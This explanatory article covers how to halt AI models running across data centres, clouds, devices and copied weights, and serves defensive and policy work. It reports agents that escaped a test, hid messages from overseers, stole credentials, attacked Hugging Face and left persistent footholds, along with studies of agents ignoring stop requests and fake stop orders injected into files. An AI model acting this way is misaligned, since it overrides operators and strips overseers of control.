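# Switching off AI that runs in many places: data centres, clouds, devices and copied models

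## What must be stopped, and where it runs

The developer of a large AI model usually runs many copies of it in data centres, and other companies may run more. If the developer has published the model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it too. Here, a halt means stopping every running copy of a model, or of a class of models, and keeping them stopped.

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, promptly introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The company would do this by disabling or throttling technical processes, not by using a physical switch.

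People who argue about whether this can work tend to start from one of two claims. One is that you can always unplug a computer. President Trump, quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, says we "always have something to stop them". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more careful in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, saying that a cutoff at a local level is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable". A forum essay, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, applies the claim to the whole industry. It argues that the most advanced AI still depends on large, visible sites that need permits and huge amounts of electricity, so whoever controls the electricity has leverage over it. The essay concedes that off-grid generators and computing spread over many sites would weaken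 that leverage.

The opposing claim is that a distributed system has no single plug. Axios notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI drew a comparison with a factory, where one big switch stops every machine. He told Hall that such a switch for AI is more an aspiration than a reality. Vermeer agrees with this claim too, and calls a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". His two views are consistent because people unplug individual machines, while many machines can run the same model. How far each claim holds depends on how much hardware one copy needs and who controls that hardware.

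### From a file to an answer

A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights or parameters. The file does nothing by itself, and people can copy it like any other file. To use it, an operator loads it into the memory of one or more accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and one running copy is called an instance. An instance that receives no requests just occupies memory.

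When somebody types a question into an app, the app sends the text over the internet to the operator's front-end servers, which check the account and pass the question to an instance with room for it. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This takes little computation compared with running the tokens through the model. The newsletter essay *Who run Bartertown?* estimates that running the model takes several trillion operations for a short question and a modest answer, which is about right. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 52 billion parameters at a time needs roughly 100 billion operations per token, or 10 trillion for an answer of 100 tokens.

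The accelerators first read all the tokens of the question together and store intermediate results. They then produce the answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before, and the tokens travel back to the user as they appear. A large model's weights are split across several accelerators, which exchange partial results continually as a token moves through the model. The recipe in *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, from the widely used open-source model-serving program vLLM, splits one copy across eight accelerators by default. Some operators also use separate machines to read the question and produce the answer, an arrangement that the cloud company Vultr has tested, so one reply can involve two groups of chips.

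This makes a single large instance easy to break. If one of its eight accelerators loses power, the instance stops, because no other chip in the group has the missing slice. The service as a whole is much harder to break, because an orchestrator, the software that decides which programs run on which servers, restarts the ones that stop. Unless somebody changes its settings first, it will also replace an instance that an engineer has killed on purpose. Several instances of a smaller model can share one server. Vultr fitted four or eight on a server in its tests, so a single power cable can feed eight copies.

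An agent is another component, a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out what the output specifies, for example by running commands or sending messages. That program may run on a laptop or a rented server far from the accelerators.

### How much hardware one copy needs

The memory needed for a copy's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. One trillion parameters at one byte each come to 1,000 GB. A B200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators, has 192 GB, according to the GPU rental company Thunder Compute, so the weights need at least six. In practice the operator uses eight, because a standard server contains eight and the instance also needs memory for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. Vultr gives the total memory of an eight-B200 server as 1.43 TB, which leaves about 430 GB for those results.

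Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, which reduces computation but not memory use. Mistral Large 3, from the French developer Mistral, uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters at a time, and Thunder Compute points out that the operator must still load all 675 billion before the first token appears.

Its successor, Mistral Large 4, is a real model with a trillion parameters. Mistral released it in October 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights, and ranks it as the best such model for coding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that it uses 52 billion parameters per task, and that a compressed version, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, runs on four B200s or the newer B300s. At half a byte per parameter, a common figure, the weights take up 500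 GB, so a copy fits in the 768 GB of memory on four B200s, which is half a server.

Bigger models exist, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take 1.4 TB, according to the cloud company Northflank. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which Northflank treats as advice for serving many users at a useful speed, not as a confirmed minimum. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a model listing for Dell customers, names a Dell server with B300s as a compatible platform.

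At the small end, a model with 30 billion parameters at half a byte each needs 15 GB, which fits on one 24 GB consumer graphics card. Hobbyists already run larger models on such cards. In *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, Bartlett (2026) ran NVIDIA's 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on a second-hand 24 GB gaming card at about 90 tokens a second. At half a byte per parameter the model would have needed 37 GB, so it was presumably compressed further. The median price of such a card on eBay was $1,580. Heavy compression can reduce quality, though. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 7.2 GB, or about two bits per parameter. The model got 12 of 47 items right on a sorting test, while a less compressed version got 19.

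The sum holds for the computer as a whole, because the weights have to be stored somewhere, but an owner who accepts slower running can use fewer accelerators. According to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a company called Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card by adding a large amount of ordinary computer memory. Anyone who looks for copies of a large model by counting data-centre chips will miss machines like that one.

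### Where the copies are

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. The sites that could run it fall into a few groups, which differ mainly in who can reach them.

| Where the weights are | Who can stop a copy there | The difficulty |
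|---|---|---|
| Servers the developer owns or rents | The developer; the owner of the site | The orchestrator restarts what people stop |
| Partner clouds that sell the model | The cloud company, often at the developer's request | Two companies must act together |
| Customers' own servers | The customer; the data centre that houses the servers | The developer may have no access |
| Personal devices | Whoever holds the device | The device may be offline |
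| Public download sites | The site can delete the file | Earlier downloads remain |
| Unauthorised copies | The owner of the hardware | The owner may be the thief, or may not know |

The servers a developer treats as its own often belong to another company. Elon Musk's Colossus 1 site sells computing power to Anthropic and Colossus 2 sells it to Google, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), while OpenAI works with Oracle and Crusoe on its Stargate campuses. At these sites the developer can stop its software, but another company controls the building and its power supply. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a particular stop, and warn that this may not be the technology's developer or owner.

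Open-weight models can run on customers' servers, and Mistral advertises self-hosting as a reason to choose Large 4. Closed-weight models can run there too. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model for private use, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent or its hardware. If the agent gets out of control, the developer cannot shut it down, and the task passes to the firm, then to the data centre operator, then to network companies and finally to the electric utility. The scenario requires no new technology.

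Small models can also run on home computers and phones. NVIDIA lists versions of Mistral's Ministral 3, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, for programs that run models on home computers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. A remote command can't reach a phone in that state until it reconnects.

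An unauthorised copy of a closed model runs outside its developer's control, either because someone stole the weights or because the model copied itself. Unlike the other groups, it has no customer list or account to start a search from.

### One agent, one model, or all of them

Switching off an AI can involve very different amounts of machinery. Stopping one agent means ending its program and cancelling the passwords and access tokens it uses. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product for this. Axios reports that the product's operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that the product then blocks the agent's credentials. Everyone else can still use the underlying model.

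Stopping a model means ending every instance of its weights, so someone has to decide which versions count as the same model. A developer may hold many checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights, and customers who train a model further produce versions that differ from the original but keep most of its abilities. A halt that covered only one exact file would not stop these other versions.

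Stopping all of one company's models affects more machines than stopping a single model, but investigators don't have to work out which model is at fault. The AI Kill Switch Act takes this company-level approach and would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Stopping all the models also cuts off every customer, including those with no connection to the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues make the same point about hardware. An operator may disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, but disconnecting the data centre does more collateral damage.

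Some people want the ability to stop all advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects the current course of AI development to end in human extinction, calls for an "off switch". Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, proposes mechanical breakers that would cut power to the internet in an emergency. A halt to all advanced AI would have to reach beyond a few American companies. In July 2026 Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months. Any definition of advanced AI that includes this year's closed models will soon include open models that people have already downloaded.

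### Three tests of a halt

Time to stop is the time between the decision to act and the moment the last copy within reach stops producing output. Detection comes earlier and may take much longer. Human judgement can take up most of the time to stop, since pulling a cable takes only seconds once somebody is next to it. Axios reports that since the July incident, OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

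The share of copies reached is the number stopped divided by the number that were running. A developer can calculate this for its own servers because it can count the instances there, but nobody knows how many copies of an open-weight model are running. How much a shortfall matters depends on the purpose of the shutdown. If engineers stop 99% of 10,000 running instances, the remaining 100 have far less capacity to do harm at scale, but each still contains the complete weights, and whoever controls one can make more.

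Copies that have been shut down must also stay off. An orchestrator may restart an instance, failover may automatically transfer the work to a healthy site, or a customer may reload the file from a disk. Feldgoise and colleagues list how to evaluate and verify a shutdown among the questions to settle when ordering one. Checking once is not enough, since a server can start running the model again after the check. The hardest case is a system that acts to keep itself running. Colgan and colleagues conclude that shutting down such a system is unlikely to work if it can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

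## Stopping a model inside its developer's own systems

A halt is easiest on servers the developer controls, because engineers there can change the settings that keep instances running. The order in which they act still matters. Suppose a company decides to stop a model that is answering customers, driving agents and doing research work in-house, all at once. Its engineers should take these steps:

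1. Refuse new requests. One change at the front-end servers cuts off every instance behind them, and engineers can undo it in seconds if the alarm was false.
2. Revoke the credentials that agents hold. An agent's program may be on a machine the developer can't reach, where it can go on carrying out commands it has already received.
3. Set the desired number of instances to zero. The orchestrator then ends the running copies and doesn't replace them.
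4. Block the loading of the weights. Otherwise a scheduled job, a colleague or an intruder can start the model again under another name.
5. Isolate every checkpoint and derived model. An earlier or retrained version may have the same fault.
6. Preserve the evidence. Investigators need it to work out what happened and whether a restart is safe. Copying it can take hours, so it comes last, but engineers should switch off the automatic deletion of logs at the start.

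### Requests and credentials

Refusing requests stops chat and also stalls agents the next time they call the model. But replies in progress continue unless engineers cut them off, and a developer's own researchers may send requests straight to the instances, bypassing the public front end. Engineers have to close those internal routes separately.

An agent that has been cut off from its model may still hold passwords and tokens (temporary digital passes) for mail accounts, databases and rented servers. Its program may also be able to switch to another company's model. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Some services still accept revoked tokens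 because they check only the signature and expiry date, so engineers must block the agent at those services.

### Why the specification must change first

*Controllers*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source orchestrator Kubernetes, compares controllers to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature you set. Controllers are small programs that repeatedly compare the software that is running with what the specification requires, then correct any difference.

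Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and a component called a ReplicaSet keeps a specified number of identical pods running. Suppose each pod holds one instance of a model and the specified number is 200. If an operator kills 50 pods, the ReplicaSet creates 50 more, and if the operator kills all 200, it creates another 200. According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, pods are replaced whatever the reason for their loss, which is useful when a server breaks down. But if the operator first changes the specified number to zero, the ReplicaSet deletes all 200 pods and does not replace them.

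The operator has to change the number in the right place. A ReplicaSet usually belongs to a higher-level component called a Deployment, which has its own number. If the operator sets the ReplicaSet to zero while the Deployment is still set to 200, the Deployment's controller will restore the ReplicaSet's number. An autoscaler may also be adjusting the number to demand, between a minimum and a maximum. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler suspends itself when someone sets the number to zero, but if an operator leaves one instance running, it will raise the number to its minimum again. Some other autoscalers start instances from zero as soon as a request arrives, which is another reason to refuse requests first. Many companies keep their settings in a central repository and run software that reapplies them, so engineers must change the number there as well.

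Setting the replica count to zero in the specification doesn't guarantee that every instance has stopped. Pods can take a long time to shut down, and they keep using the hardware until they do. Recent versions of Kubernetes count these terminating pods separately, so an engineer can watch that number fall. Kubernetes also has an option to delete a ReplicaSet but leave its pods running. An operator who used it by mistake would see the ReplicaSet disappear from the list while 200 instances kept running with nothing managing them. Engineers therefore need to check what is running on the servers and have a way to stop servers directly in case the control plane is down.

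### Weights, old versions and evidence

The model's weight files remain after engineers stop its instances. Engineers can withdraw permission to read the files from central storage, or disable the key that decrypts them. But servers often keep local copies so that instances can start faster, and blocking central storage doesn't affect these copies. Engineers also have to delete them or take the servers out of use.

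Finding the other versions depends mostly on record-keeping. A computer can identify exact copies of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Compressing a model or training it further changes the hash completely, so a search for the original's hash misses every derived model. The developer can find those only if it has recorded which model each one came from. Engineers should move these files to storage that very few people can open rather than delete them, because deletion would destroy evidence and the investigation may clear some of the versions.

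Stopping an instance destroys any evidence held only in the accelerator's memory, including the conversations in progress. Kubernetes lets an operator set a pod aside for debugging or data recovery by changing its label, which detaches it from its ReplicaSet. The ReplicaSet then immediately creates a replacement, unless the operator has also lowered the desired number of pods. Reducing that number to zero won't remove the detached pod, because it no longer belongs to the set. An instance kept for evidence is a copy of the model that is still running, so engineers should cut its network connection, copy what they need and then end it by hand.

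### Why a stop can't depend on the model

None of these steps involves asking the model to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried asking an agent to stop. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent program running on a Mac mini in her home, and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

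Her real inbox was much bigger. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, its size triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit, and the instruction to wait was lost. Yue's screenshot shows the agent issuing commands to delete mail in bulk. She asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and then told it to stop three times in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue later told the agent she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

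Goldman says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Either way, an ordinary software fault was enough to make a spoken instruction fail. A message asking an agent to stop is text that the model has to process, and it may arrive late or be given less weight than the task. Killing the agent's process works without the model having to read anything.

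*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared two ways of stopping an agent, using six models. Asking the agent to stop worked in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. A separate program that ended the agent's loop when the stop signal appeared worked in all 120, and it never triggered in 60 trials without a signal. The program ends the loop automatically, so it could hardly fail, but it works only on a loop that the operator controls. Models also sometimes resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven current models complied with every request to stop.

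But ending the agent's loop doesn't always stop its actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop functions in six frameworks (software kits for building agents), including LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. This usually happens because the framework hands a task, such as sending an email, to a worker thread, which runs alongside the main part of the program. Cancelling the run stops only the main part, so the worker thread still sends the email.

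The five frameworks that can require human approval before an action had a similar flaw. Actions running in parallel with the approval request went ahead while the person was still deciding. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, and all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval went through during the pause, so clicking "reject" would have been too late to stop them.

Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. Once someone cancels the run, the gate blocks any further actions. It blocked every violation in the tests, provided that no action can bypass it. Revoking credentials has much the same effect, but the receiving service does the blocking. The stray thread still tries to send its email, and the mail server rejects it.

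### How a partial rollback made things worse

Engineers often want to repair a faulty system while it runs by going back to an earlier version, and sometimes this is enough. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter its users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and gave users an earlier version. A rollback leaves a model running, so it helps only if the older version is sound and every server ends up with it.

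Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software change went wrong on one server. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, Knight started installing new code on the eight servers of its automatic order router on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

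At about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that identified the error. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Once trading started, the eighth server sent out orders continuously because the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades no longer worked. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so orders reaching those servers activated Power Peg there too.

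Within about 45 minutes, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million for each minute the router stayed connected. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped new trades without anyone having to understand the bug.

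A developer that rolls back a model on some of its servers runs a comparable risk. If an old checkpoint can still be loaded, requests may reach it, and it may have the same fault with fewer safeguards. Engineers can avoid this by cutting off requests to every server before changing the software on any of them, then blocking access to the old checkpoints before anyone restarts the service.

### Manual, two-person and automatic triggers

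A person or a program has to start the procedure. The choice of trigger affects how quickly the stop begins and how often it happens by mistake.

| Trigger | Speed | False alarms | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Minutes or more, and only if someone is watching | The person can check first | One insider or stolen account can stop the service |
| Two people | Slower, since both must be reachable | A second opinion catches some mistakes | An attacker needs two accounts, but one person can block a stop by refusing |
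| Automatic | Seconds or less after detection | Depends on how sensitive the detector is | Anyone who can imitate the signal can stop the service |

People are too slow to stop some incidents. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent at a real company that gained extra permissions and finished a deletion in nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an alert, judge it and press a button. Knight had the same problem, though its incident unfolded more slowly. Its main risk monitor produced no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the total passed it. Knight already had automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build one. At OpenAI, people still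 make the decision, under the 30-minute rule, but *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company's engineers are working on automatic procedures for severe cases.

An automatic trigger works only if its detector catches the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that 20 of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs and only eight were detected in every run. A more sensitive detector would catch more attacks, but it would also stop more harmless work. MuleSoft, whose product can restore an agent in seconds, argues that operators will act sooner if a stop is easy to reverse. This is convincing for a single agent, but restarting a large model takes longer because each server must reload hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

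It therefore makes sense to automate the steps that are easy to undo. A program can refuse requests or suspend an agent's credentials on suspicion alone, and people can then decide whether to shut down the instances and isolate the files. If the alarm is false, customers lose a few minutes of service.

Attackers may also use the stop function. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in files that agents read during their work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 orders, GPT-5.6 Sol for 12 and Claude Fable 5 for one. Munirathinam's interceptor has the same weakness by design, because it looks for the stop signal in the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker may be able to write text. A stop command should come through a management channel that checks who sent it.

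A two-person rule would protect against a malicious employee, but it would delay an emergency stop. It suits less urgent decisions better. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of Knight's installation, days before the emergency, could have averted the whole incident. For an AI model, a sensible arrangement is to let any one of several people stop it but require two to restart it or delete its weights, because a mistaken restart can bring the danger back, whereas a mistaken stop interrupts some service. The people on that list need to know that they are on it. According to the survey of halting rules in *The Law of Stop* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations in its risk framework to assign responsibility for deactivating AI systems.

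### What the products do, and who has tested them

Several companies now sell what they call kill switches, and the products differ a lot. The one described in ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* is mainly a cost control. It looks for faulty triggers that make an agent process the same records repeatedly, which runs up charges. It checks once a day and, by default, only sends warning emails. If the customer turns on enforcement, it disables a trigger on the third consecutive day it detects the problem. This may save a company money, but it wouldn't stop an agent that is deleting files.

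Okta has a manual procedure for cutting off an agent's access but says it has no automatic kill switch yet. It advises customers who need a quick response to set up their own alerts and written instructions.

MuleSoft's product, which sits between agents and models, comes closest to the name. MuleSoft's announcement says it blocks a quarantined agent across all model proxies, the gateways through which requests pass. But according to MuleSoft's instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, customers must apply the policy to each gateway separately, and the feature works only on gateways they manage themselves. It identifies an agent by an exact match with its registered name, so an agent that obtained a second identity would get through. The product also flags suspicious behaviour, but it doesn't quarantine an agent until a person has reviewed the case.

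Staufer and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 leading agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and wrote to their developers. Many of the systems have no documented way to shut down a rogue agent, according to ZDNET's summary, quoted in beSpacific's *MIT – AI agents are fast, loose and out of control*. Some may have a shutdown method that the developer hasn't described, but a customer would have to find it during an emergency.

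Outside tests have covered only parts of the problem. Khan examined open-source frameworks because closed, company-hosted platforms can't be run on a researcher's own machine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This tested whether Anthropic would notice a problem, which is where it has concentrated its effort, but not whether it could then stop a model. MuleSoft advises customers to practise before an emergency by stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work. No large developer appears to have published results from a timed drill of this kind for a whole model, with a count of the instances still running at the end.

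## How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

OpenAI has not published a drill, but its technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a real emergency in detail. The report gives some times to the minute, so readers can work out how long the halt took.

The agents should have been easy to stop. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no customers, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards was also involved, while the ordinary version stayed on sale. Agents running on both models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must write a working attack on a flawed program. They reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a server that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

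OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test had launched tens of thousands of agents, so anyone who wanted to stop only the attackers would have had to identify them first. The attack also had no leader whose removal would have ended it. One of the main coordinators sent roughly 10% of the assignments while it was active, and it had taken over from an earlier agent.

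### The chances to stop earlier

Since May, the agents had been using Artifactory to leave each other notes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent doing this in late May and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The responders had diagnosed the problem correctly two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. If they had stopped it by mistake, OpenAI would have lost some test results.

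The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that somebody had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the known flaw blocked and the message board gone. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and by 16:01 that day they had a new message board, this time writing messages into folder names.

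The responders rebuilt the Artifactory server, but the larger fault was in the model. It had trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use, and rebuilding the server did not change what it had learned. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although its on-call staff had found it eight days earlier.

### Ten days from the alert to the last checkpoint

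On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions. This alert led to the halt, but the agents kept gaining access while responders investigated.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert | – |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors | 2 h 40 min |
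| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server | 3 h 56 min |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 20 July, first hours | Responders end six pods that agents had created, disable 311 Artifactory repositories and remove 22 administrator accounts | About 13 h |
| By 23 July | Staff report that all the model family's workloads are shut down, and lock its weights | 4 days |
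| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the model and its derivatives | 6 days |
| 29 July | Staff find another checkpoint from the family and shut it down | 10 days |

OpenAI dealt with the test first and the model later. After responders had started ending the runs, they changed ExploitGym so that it would not start, which kept anyone from relaunching it by accident. They also cut the test machines' outbound network access and eventually removed Artifactory from the test environment.

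Stopping the model went less smoothly. If staff had shut down every workload by 23 July, nothing should have been left to stop on the 25th, and OpenAI hasn't explained what was still running. Perhaps the first count missed some training jobs or derived models. The checkpoint found on 29 July handled little traffic, which is presumably why it took so long to find. OpenAI needed ten days even though it controlled every system it had to search.

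OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Some evidence suggests that the model stayed off. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. These restrictions also prevented the investigators from running experiments on it.

It is also unclear how much the halt covered. Some of the agents active on 19 July were running on a different internal model, a relative of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra. They found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used them to make themselves administrators. Shutting down the first model a week earlier would have left those files in place. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the family it shut down included this second model. It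 also doesn't say how many instances it ended, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the running copies each step reached.

### Which part took longest

A halt involves noticing the problem, deciding to act and carrying out the decision. OpenAI's times allow a rough estimate for each.

| Part | Measured from | Measured to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First data taken from a Hugging Face server (11 July, 04:38) | Alert (19 July, 12:03) | 8 days 7 h |
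| Decision | Alert | First runs stopped (19 July, 17:37) | At most 5 h 34 min |
| Execution | First runs stopped | Last known checkpoint shut down (29 July) | About 10 days |

By this count, execution took longest, at ten days. But OpenAI has not said when it decided to stop the whole model as well as the test, so it may have spent some of that time deciding. It spent much of the rest finding things. The mechanical part of the shutdown seems to have been fast, because OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July.

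The delay in detection did more harm. The attack on Hugging Face had ended almost six days before the alert, so OpenAI's halt did not help to end it. The figure of eight days also understates the delay, because it ignores an earlier security alert on 27 June, the first of the incident. The first stop came 22 days after that alert because of the decision to let the run continue, which better detectors would not have changed. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

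### An accidental halt

The attack had one big interruption. Around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why.

Ending a large share of the instances, coordinators included, probably slowed the attack a good deal, but it didn't stop it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's records by the IT company noze, lists 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Some of the fall may be because the agents had learned little at Hugging Face that helped them cheat on their test. The agents still running had the passwords and methods that others had posted on the message board. Late on 12 July they got into Hugging Face's private company network, and within two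 hours they had downloaded source code.

### What lay on other companies' systems

OpenAI could stop its agents, but it had no control over what they had left elsewhere. The agents had installed a script on Hugging Face's servers, and it checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. They had also set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines. If OpenAI had stopped every agent on 12 July, the script would have received no new commands from them, but it would have kept checking, and the stolen passwords would still have worked.

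Even inside OpenAI, some effects outlasted the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that set trip-wires, small programs designed to send information to the message board after the agents had finished.

Hugging Face had to remove the agents from its own systems, and did so before it knew whose they were. Its security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about two days and ten hours after the first data left a server. Several of the company's security tools had picked up signs of the attack earlier, but nobody had connected them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

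Hugging Face's staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what needed removing. They tried commercial AI models first, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

The agents had also used other companies' services. They took over a container (an isolated program environment) that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and launched attacks from it. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI has not said who cleaned up the customer's container, or when. The agents also stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a password they had found on a public website. OpenAI started a process to preserve those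 files and take them down.

For several days neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to ask it to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

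### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change to how it decides to stop agents is the 30-minute rule. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Automated monitors now check what agents do and read their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that run on every token and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, before the responders' own 30 minutes begin.

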